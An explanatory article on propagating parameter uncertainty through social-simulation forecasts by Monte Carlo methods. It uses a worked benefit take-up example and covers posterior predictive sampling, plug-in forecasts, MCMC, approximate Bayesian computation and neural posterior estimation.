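# Monte Carlo propagation of parameter uncertainty in forecasts of social outcomes

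## Simulation models of society and their uncertain rules

Monte Carlo propagation of parameter uncertainty is a method of forecasting with a simulation model when the forecaster does not know its exact parameter values. The forecaster draws many plausible sets of values at random, runs the model with each set, and reports the distribution of the results instead of a single figure. In forecasts of social outcomes, the parameters usually describe behaviour, such as how often people claim a benefit, have a child, change jobs or pass on an infection.

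A simulation model of society is a computer program that applies rules of behaviour to a list of simulated people, households or firms. One rule might be that each household entitled to a certain benefit takes it up (actually receives it) with probability 0.4. The 0.4 is a rule parameter, a number inside a behavioural rule. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entitled household, counts the household as a claimant if the number is below 0.4, and then adds up the claimants. A run is one execution of the program with one set of parameter values and one stream of random numbers. For 1,000 entitled households, one run might end with 393 claimants and another, with fresh random numbers, with 411.

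A formula generates the model's random numbers from a starting number called the seed. Axtell and Farmer note in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that a run is therefore typically deterministic, meaning that the same starting conditions and seed give the same behaviour every time. A modeller who changes one parameter, keeps the seed and gets a different total knows that the parameter caused the difference. To find out what the model produces in general, the modeller repeats the run with many seeds.

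Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, writes all this in one line:

$$x = F(\theta, s(0), e(0))$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, $\theta$ is the set of parameters, $s(0)$ is the starting state of every individual and $e(0)$ is the starting state of their surroundings. $F$ is the whole program, including its random draws, so the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. In the benefit example, $\theta$ is a single number, the probability of take-up.

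### Three families of model

Microsimulation applies rules to records of individual households, usually taken from a survey. Axtell and Farmer credit the economist Guy Orcutt and co-workers with pioneering it in 1961, and governments and researchers still use it, mainly to estimate the effects of policy changes. A current example is UKMOD, a tax and benefit model of the United Kingdom. It uses a survey of 16,754 households, weighted to represent about 28.8 million, and contains rules very like the one above. *UKMOD Country Report 2023-2030* (Van de Ven and Popova, 2026) lists a take-up probability for each type of claimant. The probability is 0.97 for the Scottish Child Payment among families with a child under six, 0.69 for the main part of Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners, and 0.32 for Working Tax Credit among people without children.

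When UKMOD applies these probabilities, it accounts for surveyed households that already report receiving the benefit. Suppose half of those eligible for Pension Credit report it and the target is 0.69. UKMOD keeps that half as recipients and picks 38 per cent of the remaining eligible households at random, which brings the total share to 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.69.

In an agent-based model, the simulated actors, or agents, may affect one another. Their rules can be as general as seeking greater utility or as specific as cutting prices by 5 per cent when stock exceeds a target (both examples are from Axtell and Farmer). The overall outcome results from the agents' interactions and is not written into the program. According to the history *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), modellers have traditionally given agents simple decision rules, although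 some models of financial markets use neural networks that learn.

Some of the earliest simulation models of society needed no computer. The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling*, an illustrated history of the method, describes the checkerboard that the economist Thomas Schelling used in 1971 to show that a slight preference for neighbours like oneself could by itself produce segregated neighbourhoods. The social scientist James Sakoda had built a checkerboard model of social interaction earlier but got less credit. The strength of the preference in Schelling's model is a rule parameter. He did not need to measure it in any actual city because he was asking only what could happen, but anyone forecasting segregation in a particular city would need to.

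The choice between a microsimulation and an agent-based model depends on the behaviour being simulated. If each household decides about a benefit alone, a microsimulation is enough. But *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026) cites a French study in which eligible households were more likely to claim when more of their neighbours received welfare. To include that effect, a modeller would have to let the simulated households influence each other, which would make the model agent-based and add at least one parameter to estimate.

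Population projections usually model age groups instead of individuals. Their rules are rates of birth, death and migration, which demographers apply to each group year after year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability that world population will peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The UN connects the likely peak with rapid falls in fertility in populous countries, so much of the change in probability presumably reflects what demographers learned about birth rates over that decade.

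### How well anyone knows the numbers

UKMOD treats its probabilities as exact. Van de Ven and Popova enter them as constants, using the mid-point where the official statistics give a range for take-up. They mention that, as far as they know, the government has not updated its statistics for people below pension age since 2021. Users can change the constants and see how the results change, but by default the width of the official range does not affect the output.

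Benefit take-up is hard to measure. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of households that receive a benefit by the number entitled to it, and both numbers can be wrong. People forget to report benefits in surveys or misreport them, and surveys often lack some of the facts that determine entitlement. For Pension Credit, Popova and colleagues estimate from survey data that take-up moved between 40 and 50 per cent from 2008 to 2023, while the most recent official figure they quote is around 65 per cent. They attribute the gap mostly to measurement problems in the survey and to assumptions in simulating who is eligible.

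It would also be unsafe to borrow a typical take-up rate from elsewhere. Popova and colleagues report a study of 20 high-income countries in which fewer than one in five benefit programmes had take-up above 80 per cent and almost a quarter had 40 per cent or less. Rates also change over time, and take-up of the main British working-age benefits fell from 65 to 70 per cent until 2015 to about 60 per cent by 2023.

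Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, describe the same difficulty for computer models of any kind. The code is generic and describes a specific case only once the user has chosen suitable input values. The user may not know those values and has to learn about them from observations of that case. Many modellers call this step calibration, but forecasters use that word for the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so "fitting" or "estimation" is clearer here.

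### From prior to posterior

Chopra gives two reasons why fitting often should not end with a single best value: the simulation is random, and the data cover only part of what happens in it, so several sets of parameter values may be compatible with the same observations. Fitting can instead produce a probability distribution over the values, which requires three ingredients.

The prior is the probability distribution over parameter values before the forecaster uses the data at hand. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, viewed as a function of those values: it is high for values that would often have produced such data and low for values that would rarely have done so. The posterior is the distribution over parameter values after the forecaster has used the data. Bayes' theorem connects them. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the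 data,

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

On the right, $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood. The denominator $p(y)$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on $\theta$ and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. A parameter value therefore gains weight if its likelihood is above the average $p(y)$ and loses weight if it is below.

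In an invented example, a town has 1,000 households eligible for a new benefit. Each household takes it up independently, with the same unknown probability $\theta$. The town has no take-up records of its own, but in a pilot, 8 of 20 households took up the benefit. We assume that the pilot households had the same probability of take-up as the town's households.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood of 8 claimants among 20 households is

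$$p(y \mid \theta) = \binom{20}{8}\, \theta^{8} (1-\theta)^{12}$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which 8 households claim. A uniform prior has density 1 everywhere, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the posterior is proportional to $\theta^{8}(1-\theta)^{12}$. Statisticians know this curve as a beta distribution. The density of Beta($a$, $b$) is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, which makes the posterior Beta(9, 13). The denominator of Bayes' theorem turns out to be 1/21, because under a uniform prior each possible pilot result, from 0 claimants to 20, is equally probable. Each posterior density in the table is therefore 21 times the likelihood beside it.

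| Take-up probability $\theta$ | Prior density | Likelihood of 8 in 20 | Posterior density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.114 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.180 | 3.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.120 | 2.52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

(A density is the height of a curve, and can exceed 1; probabilities are areas under it.)

The posterior has a single peak at 0.40, the share in the pilot, and a slightly longer tail on the right. Its mean is 9/22, or 0.409, a little above the pilot share because the uniform prior has the same effect on the mean as two extra households, one of which claimed. The standard deviation is 0.103, and the middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from about 0.22 to about 0.62. Because the pilot covered only twenty households, the town should expect anywhere from about 220 to 620 claimants, a large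 difference for whoever has to budget for the benefit.

### Learning about a distribution by drawing from it

A formula gives the posterior in the household example, but most simulation models have no such formula. For agent-based models, even the likelihood typically cannot be written in a usable form, as Chopra notes. Forecasters then rely on Monte Carlo simulation, in which they learn about a distribution by drawing from it many times and examining the draws.

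The mathematician Stanisław Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method in 1946 while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness. He tried to calculate the probability of winning a particular version of the game, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins. A colleague later named the method after the casino in Monaco.

The same method works on the town's posterior. Suppose the council wants to know how likely the take-up probability is to exceed one half. The forecaster has a computer draw 10,000 values from Beta(9, 13) and counts how many are above 0.5. The share will be close to the exact answer, 19.2 per cent, with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. With only 100 draws, the typical error would be about 4 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so making it ten times smaller takes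 a hundred times as many draws. The forecaster can also calculate a mean, a standard deviation or a range from the same 10,000 values, without any new mathematics.

Drawing from a beta distribution takes almost no computing time, but running a large model can take much longer. Chopra reports that simulating the 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City took 50 hours with a conventional agent-based model and five minutes with software built for the purpose.

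The council wants to know about claimants, so the forecaster runs the model with the drawn parameter values and collects the outcomes into a forecast distribution. Four things affect how widely the outcomes spread and how far they can be trusted. Parameter uncertainty is the part of the spread that comes from not knowing the rule parameters. Chance variation is the part that would remain if the forecaster knew every parameter exactly, because even at a known probability of 0.4 the town would seldom have exactly 400 claimants. Model error is the difference that remains between the model and reality at the best parameter values, for example because real households copy their neighbours and the simulated ones do not. Computing error is the inaccuracy in the estimated forecast distribution that comes from making only finitely many runs.

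McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models Using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, also treat randomness in the real system and the discrepancy between model and reality as separate problems. They add that the observations may be inaccurate, but the town example assumes that the pilot counted its claimants correctly.

The council needs to know how the forecaster carries the uncertainty about $\theta$ through the model to the number of claimants, how to interpret the resulting spread, and, if that spread is too wide to plan with, when a larger pilot would narrow it.

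## How simulation turns uncertain parameters into a forecast distribution

If the forecaster knew the take-up probability, the model alone would give the probability of every possible number of claimants. The forecaster does not know it, and so averages those probabilities over the posterior. The result is the forecast distribution, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. With $\tilde y$ for the future outcome,

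$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

Here $p(\tilde y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the outcome under particular parameter values, and the posterior $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the weight given to those values. For example, 500 claimants is quite possible if $\theta$ is 0.5 but practically impossible if it is 0.3, so the forecast probability of 500 claimants depends on how much of the posterior lies close to 0.5.

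For most simulation models nobody can solve this integral, but a computer can still draw from the distribution it defines. Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter on forecasting with the statistical programming language Stan, describes the procedure. For a simulation model it has four steps:

1. Draw one complete set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Run the model once with those values and fresh random numbers.
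3. Record the outcome.
4. Repeat, say 1,000 times.

Nobody has to calculate any weights. Step 1 produces plausible parameter values often and implausible ones rarely, so the recorded outcomes occur in the right proportions. In the town, the first five runs might look like this:

| Run | Take-up probability drawn | Claimants among 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 481 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 322 |
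| 3 | 0.41 | 415 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 569 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 297 |

Over many runs, about 19 per cent should end with more than 500 claimants. The household model is simple enough to check the simulation against a formula. For a Beta($a$, $b$) posterior and $n$ households, the mean is $na/(a+b)$, here 409, and the variance is

$$n\,\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2}\,\frac{a+b+n}{a+b+1} = 1000 \times \frac{9 \times 13}{22^2} \times \frac{1022}{23} \approx 10{,}741$$

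which makes the standard deviation 103.6 households.

The procedure is the same for a model with thousands of interacting agents. *Essential Workers at Risk* (2025), for instance, describes an agent-based model that propagates parameter uncertainty through repeated random runs to show how interventions might change an epidemic.

### What goes into each run

A "complete set" in step 1 can include more than behavioural parameters. *Data assimilation with agent-based models using Markov Chain sampling* (Tang and Malleson, 2022) treats the model's starting state and any outside influences on the agents in the same way as its unknown parameters. If the town did not know exactly how many households were eligible, the forecaster would draw that number too.

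Each run needs new random numbers in step 2 because chance also affects future outcomes. Reusing one seed for all 1,000 runs would give every simulated town the same random draws, so the results would leave out chance variation.

A more damaging mistake is to draw a new take-up probability for each household instead of one for the whole run. The forecaster is uncertain about a single number that all the households share, so if it is higher than expected, it is higher for all of them at once. Separate draws understate this uncertainty, though they look more thorough, because high draws for some households cancel low draws for others. Each household then claims independently with an average probability of 0.409, and the standard deviation of the total falls from 103.6 to 15.5.

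In step 3, it is worth storing every outcome, not only a running mean and standard deviation, because the mean may be far from any actual outcome. Tang and Malleson give the example of a crowded sports hall with an exit at each end, where everyone walks to the nearer exit. The crowd splits into two groups, and its average position may be in the middle of the hall, where nobody is.

### Predicted values and expected values

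In *Making the Most of Statistical Analyses* (2000), King, Tomz and Wittenberg recommended this kind of simulation to social scientists. They complained that researchers reported standard errors for model coefficients but then ignored that uncertainty when calculating the quantities readers cared about. They distinguished estimation uncertainty (parameter uncertainty), which comes from limited data, from fundamental uncertainty (chance variation), which comes from chance events such as weather or illness. They were writing about regression models, but their algorithms need only a way to draw parameters and a way to draw outcomes, and a simulation model supplies the outcomes.

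The four-step procedure above is their algorithm for predicted values. In their algorithm for expected values, the researcher generates $m$ outcomes for each set of parameters instead of one, and keeps only the average. If $m$ is large, the random variation in individual outcomes averages out, and the remaining differences between the averages come from the parameters. With $m = 1$, the two algorithms are the same.

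The council needs a predicted value, which is a forecast of how many households will claim next year. An expected value is the average number that would claim if the same year could be repeated many times. King and colleagues recommend predicted values for forecasting the actual result of an election or next month's exchange rate, and expected values for estimating the average effect of some factor. They illustrate both with employment in American state governments. For a state with six million inhabitants and a lower house that is 80 per cent Democratic, they predicted 106,000 full-time employees, with a 95 per cent interval from 73,000 to 149,000. They also estimated that raising the Democratic share of the house from half to two-thirds adds 7,000 employees on average, with an interval from 3,000 to 12,000. The narrower interval describes uncertainty about an average effect, so it does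 not show how far a particular state might be from its forecast.

The choice between expected and predicted values makes little difference for the town. The standard deviation is 102.5 for the expected number of claimants and 103.6 for the predicted number, which are close because chance variation across the 1,000 households mostly cancels out. The choice matters a great deal for a single household, whose outcome is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.49, while its expected value is $\theta$, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

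Some questions require predicted values. King and colleagues re-examined the 1988 Mexican presidential election, in which the ruling party, the PRI, faced two strong challengers. They used a fitted model of voter choice to simulate a vote for each person in a survey, counted the votes, and repeated this mock election 100 times. When they set every voter to believe that the PRI was getting stronger, its candidate, Carlos Salinas, won every time. When they set every voter to believe it was getting weaker, the three candidates had about equal chances of winning. Average vote shares of about a third each would not have shown how often each candidate came first.

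Estimating the expected outcome for each parameter set can take many runs. With 1,000 parameter sets and 100 runs for each, a modeller needs 100,000 runs, unless the model has a formula for its average outcome. The household model has one, since its expected number of claimants is $1000\,\theta$. The forecast distribution needs only one run per parameter set, and when the number of runs is limited, it is usually better to draw new parameter values than to repeat runs at the same ones. Suppose the town's forecaster can make 1,000 runs. With 1,000 parameter draws and one run for each, the estimated mean has a standard error of 3.3 households. With 100 draws and ten runs for each, the standard error is 10.3, nearly as large as if the forecaster had made only one run for each of those 100 draws.

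### The plug-in forecast

A simpler method, the plug-in forecast, treats one best estimate of the parameters as certain. The forecaster in the town would set $\theta$ to 0.4, the share in the pilot, and run the model many times with different seeds. The outcomes would have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}$, or 15.5, and about 95 per cent would lie between 370 and 430.

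The full forecast distribution has nearly the same centre as the plug-in forecast, but its standard deviation is almost seven times as large. Suppose the council uses the plug-in forecast and sets aside enough money for 430 claimants, believing there is only a small chance of needing more. Under the full distribution, that chance is about 41 per cent, and the probability that the number of claimants falls between 370 and 430 is less than a quarter.

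How much the plug-in forecast understates the spread depends on what it is a forecast of. With the same pilot of 20 households, the standard deviations are:

| Households in the forecast | Plug-in forecast | Full forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 103.6 |

For a single household, the two forecasts are nearly the same, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41. With two households, the posterior makes their outcomes move together, because a take-up probability that is high for one is high for the other. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) gives an example with two future yes-or-no outcomes, where the probability that neither event happens is 0.375 under the full distribution and 0.340 under the plug-in forecast. The gap is small for two outcomes, but this dependence accounts for most of the spread in a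 total over 1,000 households.

This helps explain why the plug-in method has a better reputation in some fields than it deserves here. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives the variance of the full forecast for a single new measurement from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1. After $n$ earlier measurements it is $1 + 1/n$, so after 20 it is 1.05, barely above the plug-in forecast's variance of 1. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives a more general result: under certain regularity conditions, the error in a plug-in interval's coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. But plug-in forecasts do worst when they predict a total for a large population using parameters estimated from a small sample, as forecasts of social outcomes often do.

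Very small samples can also produce absurd plug-in forecasts. If the true take-up probability were 5 per cent, a pilot of 20 households would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no claimants. The best estimate would then be zero, and the plug-in forecast would rule out any claimants in the town. With a uniform prior, the full forecast distribution would have a mean of 45 claimants. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) uses a more extreme example, in which success is more likely than not but the sample happens to contain only failures, and the plug-in method gives the worst possible forecast.

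### Drawing parameters together

Most models have many parameters, and the forecaster has to draw them jointly because the data often constrain a combination of parameters more tightly than each one separately. Suppose the town's model had two stages. A household hears about the benefit with probability $a$ and, if it has heard, claims with probability $c$. The pilot recorded only claims, so it mainly constrains the product $ac$, which should be near 0.4. The pairs (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) both fit. A forecaster who drew $a$ and $c$ separately might combine 0.8 with 0.8, which implies 640 claimants, or 0.5 with 0.5, which implies 250. Separate draws would produce these pairs as readily as the first two, even though they fit the pilot less well.

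The size of the error is easy to calculate for a sum. If two parameters have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, their sum has the variance

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

A study of housing abandonment found a correlation of −0.66 between two of its parameters. If two parameters with that correlation each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.32 = 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Drawing them separately treats them as uncorrelated, which gives 1.41 and overstates the spread by about 70 per cent. Separate draws would understate the spread if the outcome depended on the difference between the two parameters, because the correct standard deviation would be 1.82 and separate draws would still give 1.41.

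King and colleagues specifically warn against this mistake because a standard table of regression results makes it easy to commit. The table lists a standard error for each coefficient but omits the covariances between them, which researchers have to request from the software. When the posterior is a list of simulated parameter sets, with one set per row, researchers can avoid the mistake by drawing whole rows and never shuffling the values within a column.

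The same care applies when a forecaster compares two policies. Suppose a reminder letter would persuade one in ten of the households that would not otherwise claim. The expected gain is $100(1-\theta)$ households, which has a mean of 59 and a standard deviation of about 10. To get this result by simulation, the forecaster has to run both policies with the same draw of $\theta$ and subtract. If the forecaster draws $\theta$ separately for each policy, the difference still has a mean of 59, but its standard deviation is about 138. The letter then appears quite likely to reduce the number of households that claim, even though it is certain to increase it.

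### Why averaging the parameters first misleads

In the household example, a plug-in forecast that uses the posterior mean gets the average outcome right, because the expected number of claimants is proportional to $\theta$. Many models lack this proportionality, so plugging in the posterior mean can give the wrong average.

Suppose each case of an infection causes either 0.9 or 1.3 new cases on average, and the forecaster considers the two values equally likely. At 0.9, ten generations of infection multiply the number of cases by $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. At 1.3, they multiply it by $1.3^{10}$, or 13.8. The average is a 7.1-fold increase. Averaging the two values first gives 1.1, and $1.1^{10}$ is only 2.6. Neither 7.1 nor 2.6 is a likely outcome, since the number of cases either shrinks or grows almost 14-fold. But a forecaster who needs the expected number of cases, for example to estimate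 the cost of treatment, would underestimate it by a factor of almost three by averaging the values first.

By Jensen's inequality, if the outcome is a convex function of the parameter, meaning that its graph bends upwards, the average outcome is at least as large as the outcome at the average parameter. If the graph bends downwards, the inequality is reversed.

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, examine medical models that predict a patient's risk with logistic regression, which calculates the log-odds of an event and converts them to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose a patient's log-odds are equally likely to be 1 or 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84, but the plug-in probability, calculated at the mean log-odds of 2, is 0.88. Averaging over the posterior moves predictions towards one half, and it moves the extreme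 ones most. In simulations with small and medium samples, averaging improved treatment decisions as much as a noticeably larger sample would have. Sadatsafavi and Riley also show that the average probability should guide the decision, because the expected benefit of treatment rises linearly with the probability of the event and so depends only on the mean of that probability.

Rainey (2024), in *A careful consideration of CLARIFY*, objects that averaging simulated outcomes can add bias compared with plugging in the estimates directly. (CLARIFY is the software that King and colleagues released with their method.) When the graph of the outcome against the parameter bends upwards, plugging in an estimate already gives an answer that is too high on average over repeated studies, and Rainey proves that averaging over simulated parameters raises it further.

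The effect can be large, as the infection example shows. Suppose the true value is 1.1, which makes the correct multiple 2.6, and studies estimate it as 0.9 or 1.3 equally often. Plug-in forecasts then average 7.1. If a researcher instead simulates with values 0.2 below and 0.2 above each estimate, the mean multiple is 1.3 for the low estimate and 30.1 for the high one, so the simulated forecasts average 15.7.

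Rainey fixes the true parameter and asks how the estimates behave over many hypothetical studies, while the Bayesian forecaster has one study and asks what to expect given everything known. For the forecaster's question, the average over the posterior is correct as long as the posterior is reasonable. Rainey's result is still a useful warning, because most of the 30.1 comes from the value 1.5, which the researcher may have had good reason to consider implausible. When the outcome depends steeply on a parameter, the mean of the forecast can depend heavily on a few extreme draws, and therefore on the prior. The median is much less sensitive to those draws. If a single parameter drives the outcome and the outcome always rises with it, the median forecast is the outcome at the parameter's median, however the graph curves.

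### How many runs

The computing error in an estimated probability has a simple formula. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster makes $M$ independent runs, the share of runs in which it happens has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

For a probability of 0.3 and 1,000 runs this is 0.0145, so the estimate will usually be between 0.27 and 0.33. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by $\sqrt{M}$. For the town:

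| Runs | Standard error of a probability of 0.3 | Standard error of the mean number of claimants | Standard deviation of the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 10.4 | 103.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0145 | 3.3 | 103.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 1.0 | 103.6 |

The last column does not change. Additional runs give the council a more precise estimate of how uncertain the number of claimants is, but they add no information about how the town's households behave. A million runs would still give a range of about 220 to 620 claimants.

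The ends of a range take more runs to estimate than its centre, because few runs land near them. With 1,000 runs, each end of the town's 95 per cent interval has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 households. That is precise enough for a budget, but a one-in-a-thousand disaster would appear about once in 1,000 runs, and quite possibly not at all. King and colleagues, who use 1,000 draws in most of their examples, suggest repeating the whole procedure with the same number of simulations to see which digits change. They recommend using more simulations if anything important changes, and otherwise reporting only the digits that stayed the same.

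Many agent-based modellers choose the number of runs by habit. *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Vandin and Giachini, 2026) describes a way to automate the choice by connecting NetLogo, the most widely used platform for such models, to a program called MultiVeStA. The user specifies how precise the estimated mean should be. MultiVeStA makes a first batch of runs, 20 by default, and calculates a confidence interval for the mean at each point in simulated time. It stores the estimates whose intervals are narrow enough and makes further batches for the remaining points until their intervals are narrow enough too.

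Pangallo and colleagues tried this on Artificial Anasazi, a model of the households that lived in an Arizona valley between about 800 and 1350. Earlier researchers had relied on 15 runs. Getting a 99 per cent confidence interval no more than ten households wide took fewer than 20 runs for the calm first century, but between 100 and 600 for the turbulent years from 1050 to 1150. With only 15 runs, the intervals for those later years were so wide that they included the historical population, so the model appeared to agree with history when enough runs would have shown that it clearly didn't.

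Larger models can need many more runs. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) applied the same program to an agent-based model of a whole economy. They wanted to estimate average unemployment to within half a percentage point, and set comparable targets for economic growth and one firm's market share. This took an average of about 1,450 to about 14,000 runs, depending on the quantity and the experiment, whereas exploratory studies often make 50 or 100. The highest figure was for the firm's market share, which had a much finer target in absolute terms, and looser targets would require fewer runs.

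In both studies the program held the parameters fixed while it counted runs, so the runs differed only through chance variation. A forecaster can apply the same stopping rule when each run draws new parameters, but will need more runs. Estimating the town's mean to within five households with 95 per cent confidence takes about 37 runs if $\theta$ is fixed at 0.4, and about 1,650 if each run draws its own $\theta$.

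Computing error also affects the choice of parameters, since modellers often judge a set of values by running the model and comparing the output with data. Pangallo and colleagues ran the Anasazi model with 1,600 combinations of five parameters and compared the results with the historical record. The best combination differed from the one an earlier study had chosen. However, 14 combinations, including these two, fitted so similarly that the differences could have been due to chance in the runs. All 14 had the same values for the two harvest parameters, but the ages at which people died or stopped having children varied. Their average population paths were close for most of the period and furthest apart between 1000 and 1100.

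## Where the distribution over parameters comes from

The town's forecaster could draw take-up probabilities directly because the posterior was a standard distribution, Beta(9, 13). Few models allow this. How a forecaster obtains the draws depends on whether anyone can calculate the likelihood and, if there are no suitable data, on whose judgement the forecaster uses instead.

### When the likelihood can be computed

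Suppose the forecaster can calculate the likelihood at any parameter value but has no formula for drawing from the posterior. The usual method is then Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Start at some parameter value.
2. Propose another value at random, usually a nearby one.
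3. Multiply the likelihood by the prior at each of the two values, and divide the result for the proposed value by the result for the current one.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed value. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay.
5. Record the current value and return to step 2.

In the town example the prior is flat, so the ratio depends only on the likelihood. For a move from 0.4 to 0.5 the ratio is 0.120/0.180, so the walk accepts about two-thirds of such proposals. It always accepts a move from 0.5 to 0.4. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends two-thirds as much time near 0.5 as near 0.4, which matches the ratio of the posterior densities. The denominator $p(y)$ in Bayes' theorem cancels out of the ratio, so there is no need to calculate it.

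Each draw in a Markov chain depends on the one before, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent draws. A chain that stops too early may have covered only part of the posterior, which typically makes the forecast too narrow.

### Why most agent-based models have no usable likelihood

Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, explain that an economic agent-based model defines its likelihood only implicitly. Researchers can run the model to get simulated data, but they can't calculate the probability of a particular data set in a reasonable time.

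Suppose the pilot households copied their neighbours, and each could start claiming in any of 12 months. There are then about 54 trillion ways to end up with 8 claimants among 20, depending on who claimed and when. These differ in probability because each claim changes the neighbours' chances of claiming, and the likelihood is the sum of all their probabilities. Shortcuts might make this sum feasible to compute for 20 households, but are unlikely to for 20,000.

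### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the calculation of the likelihood with trial and error. In its simplest form, the forecaster repeatedly draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the model with it, and measures the distance between the simulated and real data. The forecaster keeps the value if the distance is within a chosen tolerance and discards it otherwise. The kept values serve as approximate draws from the posterior.

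In the town, the forecaster would draw $\theta$, simulate a pilot of 20 households and keep $\theta$ if exactly 8 claimed, as in the real pilot. Under the uniform prior one run in 21 succeeds, and the values kept follow Beta(9, 13) exactly. Accepting near misses saves runs but widens the posterior:

| Simulated pilots accepted | Share of runs kept | Standard deviation of $\theta$ | Standard deviation of claimants in the town |
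|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 claimants | 5% | 0.103 | 104 |
| 6 to 10 | 24% | 0.120 | 121 |
| 3 to 13 | 52% | 0.174 | 175 |
| Any number | 100% | 0.289 | 289 |

With the loosest tolerance the forecaster has learned nothing, and the posterior is just the prior.

Data on an economy or an epidemic contain many numbers, and a simulation almost never matches them all. If five independent counts each matched in one run out of 21, all five would match about once in four million runs. Modellers therefore compare a few summary statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation between successive values. Dyer and colleagues note that the method's success often depends on this choice. Statistics that lose information about the parameters widen the posterior on average. For example, a forecaster who recorded only whether anyone in the pilot claimed would learn very little about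 $\theta$.

ABC can also make a forecast too narrow, for example if the forecaster averages many runs to remove noise before comparing them with the data. The average number of claimants over many simulated pilots is close to $20\theta$. If the forecaster keeps only averages between 7.5 and 8.5, $\theta$ must lie between about 0.375 and 0.425, and the standard deviation of the forecast falls from 104 claimants to about 21. But the real pilot happened only once, and it could easily have produced 8 claimants with $\theta$ at 0.3 or 0.5.

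### Neural posterior estimation

ABC throws most of its runs away. Neural posterior estimation uses all of them to train a neural network, a flexible function with many internal numbers that a computer adjusts to fit examples. The forecaster draws parameter sets $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ from the prior and runs the model once with each, which gives simulated data $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The network takes a set of data as input and gives a probability distribution over parameters, $q(\theta \mid x)$, as output. Training adjusts it to minimise

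$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_i \mid x_i)$$

This quantity is small when the network assigns high density to the parameters that produced each set of data. For example, the values of $\theta$ behind all the simulated pilots with 8 claimants follow the posterior for that result, Beta(9, 13), and no other distribution makes the quantity smaller on average for those pilots. With enough runs and a flexible enough network, training therefore produces the posterior for every possible pilot result, and the forecaster only has to enter the real one.

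A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a network to estimate $p(y \mid \theta)/p(y)$, the factor that multiplies the prior in Bayes' theorem. The forecaster can then draw from the posterior with MCMC.

In *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026) tested neural posterior estimation on a model in which workers lose jobs and move between occupations. The model has three parameters: the rate at which workers lose their jobs, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. The team generated data with known parameter values and checked whether the method recovered them. The posteriors were broad with ten standard summary statistics, but much more concentrated around the true values when a second network learned its own summaries of the data. This suggests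 that the standard statistics had lost information, which would make a forecast too wide.

A posterior can also be narrow because the network has overfitted. Suppose only three of the simulated pilots had 8 claimants, and their values of $\theta$ happened to be 0.38, 0.41 and 0.43. A network that fits these examples too closely will produce a narrow peak around 0.41, and the forecast will also be too narrow. The usual precaution is to set aside some of the simulated pairs and stop training when the network no longer improves on them.

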